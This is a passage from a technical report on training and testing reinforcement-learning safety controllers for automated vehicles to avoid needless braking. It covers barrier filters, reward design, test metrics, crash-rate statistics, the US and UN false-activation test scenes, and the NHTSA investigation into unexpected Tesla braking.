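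None of De Cooman and Suykens's policies crashed in training or testing. The other cars in their highway simulator followed fixed driving rules without randomness, so the result shows that the bounds work when traffic is fairly predictable. It is weaker evidence that they work when other drivers brake or swerve without warning.

A designer can use the same rule against over-braking by letting the controller intervene only when the car fails the test or is close to failing it. The controller then couldn't brake at 40 metres, however much its network overestimated the danger. This limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't fix the reward, because the controller would still brake every time the rule allowed. The rule would also prevent early braking for a cut-in, and the ability to brake early is one of the main reasons to use a learned controller.

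Hand-written rules are also incomplete, because nobody can list every danger. When Peng and colleagues replaced their guardian's switch with a rule based on the distance to other cars and the road edge, the learner's success rate fell from 85% to 57%.

### Recovery policies and barrier filters

A *recovery policy* is a second trained policy that takes over only when the estimated risk of a violation exceeds a threshold. This should prevent needless braking, as long as the risk estimate stays low in ordinary traffic.

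A *control barrier function* assigns each situation a safety margin, such as one based on the distance to the nearest car, and a filter uses it to check single actions, blocking any that would shrink the margin too quickly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, compared several such methods on whole driving policies at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Their own filter loosens when the policy's estimates of future return have low uncertainty and tightens when uncertainty reaches the top few percent of its usual range. A drive counts as frozen if it times out because the car made too little progress, and violations include collisions and traffic offences.

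| Method | Reached the goal | Froze | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% |
| Limit on average cost, one multiplier | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Recovery policy | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| Fixed barrier filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Adaptive barrier filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The recovery policy froze in 42% of drives and still had more violations than the policy with an average limit. Li and colleagues attribute this to its rigid threshold. The fixed filter came close to having the fewest violations, but it did so because the vehicle hardly moved.

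The two filters performed differently partly because of how they were tuned. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of barrier filter, and for at least one of them they chose the settings that gave the fewest violations, a measure on which a stationary car does well. A fixed filter also tuned for progress might have frozen less. The adaptive filter also did worse in denser traffic, with violations in 7.9% of drives compared with 3.4% for the fixed filter. It still reached the goal in 86.3% of drives in that traffic, compared with 8.5% for the fixed filter.

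### Changing the driver's action as little as possible

The filter built by Oh and colleagues chooses the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

margin after the action ≥ g × margin now.

The margin is a trained network's estimate of the smallest distance to the track edge or another car that the best possible driving could still guarantee from that point on. The factor g is at least 0 and less than 1. With g = 0.9, one action may use up 1 metre of a 10-metre margin, but only 10 centimetres of a 1-metre margin. Corrections therefore start early and small. The usual alternative, a *last-resort filter*, does nothing until the margin reaches zero and then takes over completely.

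Oh and colleagues compared the two filters in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa with 83 people, who drove with one of them or with no help. Both filters used the same network to estimate the margin.

| Measure | Least-change filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's inputs | 0.184 | 0.305 |

(The change combines steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1.)

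The least-change filter intervened more often than the other filter, but drivers who used it felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. It also kept cars on the track much better than no filter did. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and the least-change filter did not significantly reduce collisions with the other car, even compared with no filter.

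If the researchers had counted only interventions, the last-resort filter would have looked less intrusive. A cap or penalty on the number of interventions can therefore push a controller towards the abrupt style that people liked less, so it also needs a term for the size of each change. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to passengers, because the participants held the steering wheel and felt no motion. Oh and colleagues also expected the smoothness to come from staying close to human inputs, which are smooth, and a driving system with jerky outputs would not provide smooth inputs.

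The least-change rule also limits how hard the car brakes, since braking more than necessary moves the action further from the driving system's. But the rule depends on an accurate margin estimate. If the network underestimates the margin everywhere, the filter will make small corrections everywhere.

### A safeguard that tests the driving system first

Most of these limits depend only on the traffic. The safeguard in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) also accounts for how well the driving system is likely to handle that traffic. Every 0.75 seconds, it simulates up to nine seconds of traffic, first estimating what would happen if the driving system stayed in control and then exploring alternatives such as braking or changing lane.

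The reward is 5 points for each step of driving and nothing after a crash. It contains no penalty for braking, so, as argued earlier, the safeguard can be expected to over-brake. Two conditions on its authority limit its braking. It can intervene only when the best alternative beats the driving system's choice by more than 1 point and the gap ahead is shorter than the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules require.

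The 1-point threshold (k) acts as a penalty for intervening. At the discount factor of 0.95, twelve steps of safe driving are worth about 46 points, which is the loss from an immediate crash (C). The safeguard therefore intervenes only if doing so lowers the probability of an immediate crash by at least k / C, or about 2 percentage points. A later crash loses fewer points, so the required reduction is larger.

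Cao and colleagues compared it with safeguards that assume the worst, for example that the car ahead may brake as hard as possible at any moment. Each test covered 15,000 drives of up to 30 seconds in aggressive simulated highway traffic. Each pair of figures in the table gives the worst-case safeguard first and theirs second.

| Driving system and safeguard | Collisions | Hard brakes | Interventions per 1,000 km |
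|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane; safeguard can only brake | 61, 54 | 666, 420 | 92.6, 58.3 |
| Keeps its lane; safeguard can also change lane | 66, 43 | 687, 28 | 96.3, 51.0 |
| Changes lane itself; safeguard can too | 106, 78 | 1,227, 416 | 167.7, 80.5 |

The drop from 687 hard brakes to 28 overstates how much less the safeguard intervened, because it replaced much of the braking with lane changes, making about 340 compared with 6. Interventions of all kinds fell by about half. In the braking-only test, which is closest to a typical safety controller, hard brakes fell by 37%, and the difference of seven collisions could easily be due to chance. The drop from 66 collisions to 43 is less likely to be due to chance.

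These results show that fewer interventions need not mean more crashes. The worst-case safeguard intervened in many situations that the driving system could handle, and it missed lane changes that would have avoided a crash. A safeguard with better predictions could make fewer errors of both kinds. In the running example, if the controller could narrow the danger down from 50 approaches to 20, it could prevent as many crashes with 20 interventions as it now does with 50.

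The trade-off remains within a single design. If Cao and colleagues raised their threshold from 1 point to 5, the safeguard would intervene less and probably let more crashes through. The safeguard also predicted other drivers' behaviour with the same kind of equations that controlled them in the simulator, an advantage it would not have in real traffic. Cao and colleagues counted all interventions together, so the tests can't show how many of the remaining ones were needless.

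### How limits fail

With a limit of 0.2 crashes per 1,000 approaches, the policy with the fewest interventions brakes in only about 44 of the 50 risky approaches. The other six or so make up about half a percent of all approaches but account for half of the crashes. If they all involved pedestrians at dusk, the average crash rate would still meet the limit. A designer can set a separate limit for each kind of situation, but must then estimate a crash rate for each one.

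Some methods learn a different multiplier for every state. This did not help in the junction tests by Li and colleagues. The policy with a multiplier for each state had violations in 13.6% of drives and froze in 22.1%, compared with 12.4% and 13.1% for the policy with a single multiplier.

The updates are also unreliable because crashes are rare. A controller that never brakes has one crash per 1,000 approaches on average, but about 37% of batches of 1,000 contain none. After such a batch, the measured X is 0 and the update lowers λ by 10 instead of raising it by 40. Larger batches reduce the noise, and a later section covers how many drives are needed. A designer could instead limit threshold breaches, which are more common, but the controller can then exploit any loophole in the risk signal.

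A controller also satisfies a limit only as written. It gains nothing by doing better than the limit, so it will give up protection that would take only a few more interventions. If the limit counts all crashes equally, the controller prevents whichever crashes take the fewest interventions to prevent, even if those are scrapes and the ones it allows are serious. A cap on activations has the same loophole as a flat activation penalty. The wording of a limit needs the same checks on paper as a reward does.

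Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. If the simulator contains crashes that no braking can prevent and the designer sets d to zero, X − d is always positive and λ rises at every update. The controller ends up braking in every approach where braking could help at all. Peng and colleagues report a similar failure when they made their switch so strict that the expert did all the driving. The learner could not reduce the expert's takeovers, and the growing multiplier damaged training. A multiplier that keeps rising is a useful sign that the limit cannot be met.

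A hard limit can likewise leave the controller with no acceptable action. A car at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 20 metres ahead needs 25 metres to stop, even under full braking at 8 metres per second squared. Every action fails the test, so a filter that only accepts or rejects actions cannot rank them. Yet full braking would cut the impact speed to about 9 metres per second. The designer has to specify what happens in such states. De Cooman and Suykens include an emergency action that is always available and slows the car as fast as possible, while Li and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

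### Thresholds that change during a drive

Tomashevskiy also objects to average limits, because a policy can meet one over a whole drive and still take a single dangerous action. His remedy gives each drive a budget of risk, measured by closeness to other vehicles or the road edge, and shares out what is left:

threshold = (budget − risk used so far) / steps left.

The filter lowers the threshold further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. It then substitutes a safer action for any action whose estimated risk is above the threshold.

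With a budget of 10 and 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the first 90 steps use 0.02 each, 8.2 of the budget is left for the last ten steps and the threshold has risen to 0.82. As long as every action stays within the threshold, the threshold rises or stays the same, because an action that uses no more than an equal share of the remaining budget leaves at least that share for each later step. Tomashevskiy instead describes the threshold as tightening while the budget runs down. Apart from the traffic adjustment, it can tighten only after a step with no acceptable action. A calm drive can therefore end with a very loose threshold, which allows risk to be concentrated in the last few seconds. Capping the threshold at its starting value would prevent this.

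In four simulated driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% without a filter to 0.7%. However, Tomashevskiy did not test a fixed threshold, so the adaptation may have contributed little. He also did not report how often the filter intervened. He argues that the filter was not simply keeping the car far from others, because minimum distances often shrank, but the paper's tables of those distances contradict each other. The junction tests by Li and colleagues are better evidence for adaptive limits, since they included fixed filters and counted the drives in which the car froze.

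## Testing a trained controller for over-braking

A crash rate doesn't measure how a controller behaves when there is no danger, so an engineer has to test it both when it should act and when it should do nothing.

Testing for over-braking takes two sets of drives, neither of them used in training. The first samples ordinary traffic, with events as frequent as they are on real roads, and includes harmless scenes that look risky, such as a car parked on the shoulder or a vehicle ahead that is about to turn off. The second contains cut-ins, sudden stops and crossing pedestrians. The iPrism scenarios were all dangerous ones, like those in the second set. Results from the two sets should be kept separate, because a pooled figure depends on how many drives of each kind the engineer included.

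Both sets need following traffic that reacts to the controlled car after a realistic delay. If the driver behind eventually brakes just as hard, the gap between the two cars shrinks by

reaction delay × speed shed.

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a needless brake that slows the car by 5 metres per second shortens the gap by 7.5 metres. A simulator whose drivers react instantly will record almost no rear-end conflicts, however sharply the controller brakes. The engineer should therefore vary both the reaction delay and the starting gap.

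### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Interventions per 1,000 km | Count each unbroken run of intervention steps once, and record how long it lasts |
| Hard brakes per 1,000 km | Count decelerations above 3.5 metres per second squared |
| Share of time stopped | Subtract the stops that the driving system makes by itself |
| Delay | Subtract the driving system's own travel time on the same route |
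| Rear-end conflicts per 1,000 km | Count the times when the vehicle behind drops below a TTC of 2 seconds |
| Crashes per 1,000 km | Record impact speed and which vehicle struck which |

The limits of 3.5 and 2 are choices, and the engineer should set them before seeing any results. Each measure can detect over-braking that another misses. A controller that brakes gently in every approach produces no hard brakes, but it raises the intervention count and the delay. Measuring the share of time stopped would have revealed the simulated road users that earned a high score by hardly moving.

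Public reporting of automated driving has a similar problem when it relies on a single measure. Knox and colleagues discuss California's miles-per-disengagement figure, where a disengagement means that the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early lowers the miles per disengagement but prevents some crashes, which raises the miles per collision. A safety controller can also prevent crashes by intervening more often, so a test should report both its intervention rate and its crash rate. Critics of the California figure also object that it leaves out how difficult the driving was, which software release was running and how serious the averted outcomes would have been. An engineer can record all of these in simulation.

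Counting interventions does not show which ones were needed, which was a limitation of the rates that Cao and colleagues reported. To tell them apart, an engineer can use simulation to replay the drive from the moment of each intervention, with that intervention removed.

### Comparison with simple policies

The engineer should also run the same drives with three simple policies in place of the trained controller. Always choosing No-Op gives the driving system's own crash rate, which the engineer needs to calculate how many crashes the controller prevented. Always braking shows how many crashes braking can prevent at all. Comparing the controller with a plain TTC rule shows whether training a network was worthwhile.

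Suppose each of the 1,000 approaches in the running example stands for 1 km of driving. The table leaves out rear-end crashes and assumes the TTC rule has exact measurements.

| Policy | Interventions per 1,000 km | Crashes per 1,000 km | Interventions per crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Op throughout | 0 | 1 | none |
| Trained controller, braking in the riskiest 50 | 50 | 0.1 | 56 |
| Braking throughout | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
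| Braking when the TTC drops below 2 s | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The fixed rule performs much better here because every danger in this example is a slower car straight ahead. On cut-ins the ranking could reverse, as it did in the iPrism tests, so each type of hazard needs its own comparison. Testing the rule at several TTC limits is also fairer, since a 3-second limit gives more interventions and probably fewer crashes than a 2-second limit. If some limit matches the controller's crash rate with fewer interventions, the network adds nothing for that hazard.

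The engineer should calculate the return of every policy as well. Of the eight focus papers in which Knox and colleagues found guidance terms, only three reported returns. The other five used different measures, so a reader could not tell whether a policy crashed often because training had failed or because the reward favoured that policy.

### Retraining with each term removed

Retraining the controller without one reward term shows what that term contributes. Without the intervention penalty, interventions in ordinary driving should rise. If they don't, the penalty's weight may have been too small, clipping may have removed the penalty, or a delay penalty may already discourage interventions. Without the risk term, the controller should brake later or crash more often. Removing the comfort term should increase hard braking.

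Removing a guidance term built from a potential may make training take longer, but it should not change the final behaviour. A change in that behaviour would suggest that training had not finished or that the term breaks the conditions for safe shaping.

Overlapping reward terms can mask each other's effects. A collision penalty and a penalty for threshold breaches both discourage crashes, so removing either one might change little, while removing both would make crashes much more likely. The engineer should test removing overlapping terms together before concluding that one of them is useless.

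One retraining per term is also too few to separate the term's effect from chance. In the tests of CaRL's reward, scores varied widely between training runs that used the same settings. If the reward has five terms and the engineer trains each version five times, including the full reward, the comparison needs 30 runs. Each should be as long as the final policy's training run. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the versions they used for tuning, and a reward that looked harmless in short runs could produce different behaviour in a longer one. The comparison should use the behavioural measures above, because returns under different rewards are not on the same scale.

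Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of revision after a bad test result. The designer may adjust a guidance term that is kept separate from the true reward, or correct the reward itself if the controller's behaviour has revealed something new about which outcomes matter. For example, if a controller brakes sharply in front of motorcycles, the designer may realise that the reward left out the risk to following traffic. Knox and colleagues warn against adjusting the reward's weights by trial and error until the test results look acceptable. After any revision, the designer needs new test drives, because the old ones have influenced the design.

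### The edited-trajectory test

When the controller brakes for no apparent reason, the reward may have encouraged it or training may have fallen short. To check the reward directly, Knox and colleagues propose taking a drive that contains the bad behaviour, changing it only enough to remove the behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

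For a safety controller, the engineer resets the simulator to the step before the needless intervention, substitutes No-Op and lets the drive continue. Deleting the braking from a recording would not work, because a car that had not slowed would meet later traffic at different times. The other drivers should keep the same random settings, so that their behavior changes only in response to the controlled car.

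Suppose the driving system is already slowing for a car ahead. Without the controller, the TTC would stay at 3 seconds for one second and then rise. The controller brakes for two seconds anyway, which keeps the TTC above 4 seconds. The table shows the scores with and without the controller's braking under three of the rewards discussed earlier, using ten time steps per second.

| Reward | With the braking | Without it | Likely fault |
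|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and breaches of the 2-second limit | 0 | 0 | Missing term |
| The same, minus 0.1 per step of intervention | −2 | 0 | Training or sensors |
| Graded TTC penalty below 4 seconds, minus 0.1 per step of intervention | −2 | −4.4 | Loophole |

Under the graded penalty, the controller gains 2.4 points by braking for a hazard that the driving system had under control, so more training would only make it brake more reliably in this situation. Under the reward in the middle row, the controller loses 2 points by braking, so the written reward did not cause this intervention. Either training has not found the better policy or the sensors could not distinguish this approach from a dangerous one. If braking and not braking earn the same score, the reward lacks a penalty for needless braking.

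One replay can mislead, because it shows only one way the drive might have gone. Suppose an approach has a crash risk of 1.8% without braking, and the reward subtracts 100 for a collision and 1 for an intervention. In about 98 of 100 replays, No-Op ends safely and the braking appears to have lost a point for nothing. But No-Op's average return is −1.8, compared with −1 for braking, so the controller was right to brake under this reward. The engineer therefore has to replay each intervention many times with varied behaviour from the other drivers, or average over many similar interventions. Even with 100 replays, there is about a one in six chance of seeing no crash.

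### How many drives without a crash?

Suppose a controller completes n drives without a crash. If its true chance of a crash is p per drive, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Any crash rate above 3 / n would have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time. Engineers can therefore treat 3 / n as a 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate.

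| Drives without a crash | Upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Confirming the earlier limit of 0.2 crashes per 1,000 approaches takes 15,000 approaches without a crash. But a controller with half that crash rate would pass this test only 22% of the time. A fairer test would use 100,000 approaches and allow up to 12 crashes. The safer controller would then pass about 79% of the time, while one exactly at the limit would pass only 4% of the time.

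The upper limit rises from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n after one crash in n drives, and to about 6.3 / n after two. If the engineer changes the controller in response to a crash, the earlier drives don't count as evidence about the new version.

The formula also assumes that the drives are independent and resemble the traffic the car will meet. Running 100 scenes 150 times each, with tiny changes, gives 15,000 results but much less information than 15,000 different scenes. A simulator without low sun or wet roads can't provide an upper limit on the crash rate in those conditions, however many drives it runs.

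Estimating an intervention rate takes far less driving. At 50 interventions per 1,000 km, a 2,000 km test yields about 100 interventions, which gives the estimated rate a standard error of roughly 10%.

### Why most interventions can be false

Dangerous approaches are rare, so a controller with a low rate of false activations can still be wrong nearly every time it brakes. Suppose it brakes in 99% of dangerous approaches and in 0.5% of harmless ones. The table shows the outcomes for a million approaches.

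| Share of approaches that are dangerous | Needed interventions | False activations | Share of interventions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 2,500 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 5,000 | 98% |

The controller is the same in every row. In a test where half of the scenes are dangerous, it looks almost perfect. On a road where one approach in 10,000 is dangerous, 98% of its interventions are false. For half of its interventions on that road to be needed, its false-activation rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

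A high share of false interventions does not prove that the controller brakes too much, though. In the bottom row, it makes about 50 false interventions for each danger it meets. That rate is acceptable if every danger would have ended in a crash and the designer considers 100 needless interventions as bad as one crash. If only one approach in 100,000 were dangerous, the same controller would make about 500 false interventions per danger, which would be far too many. This is another reason to keep the two test sets separate, because the engineer can then measure both error rates in simulation and combine them using the frequency of danger on real roads, if there is a decent estimate of it.

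### The US test for false activations

Standard No. 127 contains a small test of this kind, the steel-plate and parked-car runs described at the start, with a 0.25 g limit on added braking. According to the eCFR text, the plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 millimetres thick, and the approach begins 5 seconds (111 metres) away.

Testers run each scene with and without braking by the driver. In the runs with braking, the driver releases the accelerator 47 metres from the plate or the parked cars and presses the brake at 24 metres, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. The car's total deceleration must stay below 0.65 g. These runs can reveal a system that turns ordinary braking into an emergency stop.

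The limit applies to the peak of the added braking, not its duration. A car that braked at 2.4 metres per second squared from the start of the approach would stop after 103 metres, 8 metres short of the plate, without reaching 0.25 g. The procedure requires the tester to hold the speed near 80 km/h, so a laboratory might reject such a run. Even so, a developer who borrows this test should add a limit on the total speed lost, because many of the rewards considered here encourage gentle, early braking.

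The standard is not yet in force for new cars. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 and granted parts of several petitions for changes that November, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The regulation's text as of August 2026 applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed a two-year delay, which would also move the small manufacturers' date from 2030 to 2032. The headline of its announcement is worded as if the extension were settled, but the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the binding date is still 2029 as of early December 2026.

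False activations matter more under this rule because manufacturers may not provide a control that switches the automatic braking off, except in narrow cases such as police vehicles and towing.

### UN Regulation 152

Many countries outside the United States use UN Regulation 152. Australia's Department of Infrastructure reproduces the text in *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a draft for consultation. The regulation requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. It lists four scenes for assessing this, with example speeds and times to collision:

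| Harmless scene | Speed of the tested car | TTC when it starts to turn, or when the car ahead does | TTC when the object is no longer in its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at an intersection in front of a stopped oncoming vehicle | 30 km/h, slowing to at least 10 | At most 2.8 s | At most 1.7 s |
| Following a car that slows and turns off | 40 km/h, slowing to at least 20 | At most 4.7 s | At most 2.5 s |
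| Rounding a tight bend with a car, pedestrian or bicycle just beyond the guard rail | 30 km/h, slowing to at least 21 | At most 1.6 s | At most 1.1 s |
| Changing lane before a roadworks sign | 40 km/h | At most 4.2 s | At most 3.3 s |

These scenes are a better test of a learned controller than the steel plate is, because they show the weakness of TTC as a measure of risk. On the bend, the object stays in the car's straight-line path until the TTC falls to about 1.1 seconds. A fixed rule that brakes at 1.4 seconds would brake there unnecessarily. A reward that penalises any TTC under 2 seconds would penalise a car that is driving well, and so teach the controller to brake on bends.

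Seiniger (2021), in slides on emergency braking, explains that conventional systems typically brake 1 to 2 seconds before the calculated crash. They cannot reliably determine what the driver intends, so intervening is safe only once the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. A safety controller in an automated vehicle could avoid part of this difficulty, since the driving system can send it the planned path. If that path follows a bend, a pedestrian behind a rail at the bend is not in the vehicle's way. The engineer should also test what happens when the planned path is wrong.

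Unlike the US standard, the UN text sets no maximum deceleration for the four scenes. The manufacturer explains its strategy and supplies evidence, which may come from simulation, track tests or real roads. The listed speeds and times are guidance for the testing body if it decides it needs a demonstration. This approach leaves more to the assessor's judgement, but it allows evidence from many more drives than a track can provide.

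In its separate collision-avoidance tests, the regulation lets manufacturers replace track runs with simulation if they first validate the simulator against physical tests. They must state the conditions in which the simulator is reliable and estimate how its errors affect the results. Developers of a safety controller should apply the same standard to their tests for needless braking, especially to the simulated sensors and the simulated drivers behind the car.

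### What a few track scenes cannot detect

A controller that brakes needlessly in 0.5% of harmless scenes would pass 20 independent runs about 90% of the time. By the same reasoning as for crashes, 20 clean runs are compatible with a false-activation rate of up to 14%. Track tests can therefore detect a system that reliably brakes for steel plates, but they provide little evidence about rare errors.

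They also exclude many of the conditions that might cause those errors. The US procedure rules out rain, fog, driving towards or away from a low sun, and overhead structures such as bridges and gantries. It keeps other vehicles and objects at least 7.4 metres from the car's path unless they are part of the scene. Both false-activation scenes take place in daylight. The UN text acknowledges that approval tests cannot cover all traffic conditions, and says false braking on real roads should not be so common that it tempts drivers to switch the system off.

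An official scene also loses much of its value as a test once it is in the training data. A controller trained on steel plates and pairs of parked cars may learn to ignore those but still brake for shadows. Developers should keep some harmless scenes for testing only and add new ones from road reports.

### Unneeded braking on public roads

In February 2022 the US regulator NHTSA began investigating reports of sudden braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the investigation, cited 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla 25,731, which together described about 25,900 incidents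 after duplicates were removed. NHTSA recorded no crashes, injuries or deaths.

The braking happened while the cars' adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged. NHTSA distinguishes this braking from automatic emergency braking, which runs all the time. In this report's terms, the driving system braked, and no separate safety controller was involved.

Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within 1 to 3 seconds, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph over two seconds is an average deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, above the 2.5 that the US track test allows. But the track test might not have revealed the fault, because it has no scene with shadows and takes place at 80 km/h.

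Nobody crashed, partly because the braking closed less distance than most drivers leave on a highway. If a car slows by 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres. Drivers of the braking cars also usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and no car came to a complete stop. NHTSA concluded that the hazard it could demonstrate was low, but noted that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

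Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Complaints to the agency later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain much of this decline, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, including news of a recall and of the investigation itself, so complaint counts are a poor substitute for a measured rate per 1,000 km.

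European regulators have started to look at conventional emergency braking too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that France's representative raised false activations and a fatal crash in Paris at a UN meeting in September 2025. The French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. A carmakers' association questioned whether the braking rules were the main cause of the Paris crash, because the car was travelling at 140 km/h in a city. It also pointed out that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator.

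A UN working group set up in April 2026 will revise Regulation 152. Under its terms of reference, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, the group is to investigate whether avoiding false activations in light vehicles is feasible. It plans to produce a draft in January 2028 and a formal proposal that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*.

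### Crashes prevented and the cause of the braking

Emergency braking also has a benefit to weigh against these cases. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said in the November 2026 announcement that it "prevents countless crashes", but the announcement gives no figure.

That benefit comes mostly from conventional systems that brake in the last second or two. A learned controller that intervenes earlier could prevent more crashes, but it also has more chances to brake unnecessarily, so its designer can't assume the same balance between crashes prevented and crashes caused. A field study of such a controller would have to count crashes in which the equipped car is struck from behind as well as those in which it strikes another vehicle.

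The road cases show that unneeded braking happens often enough to worry drivers and regulators, but they don't establish that a training reward caused it. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA found that some of the data was consistent with the company's mid-2021 change from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests a sensing problem. A perception error, a hand-written rule and a faulty reward can all produce the same sudden stop. To trace a stop to the reward, an investigator would need the reward formula, the training conditions and a replay of the drive with the braking removed.
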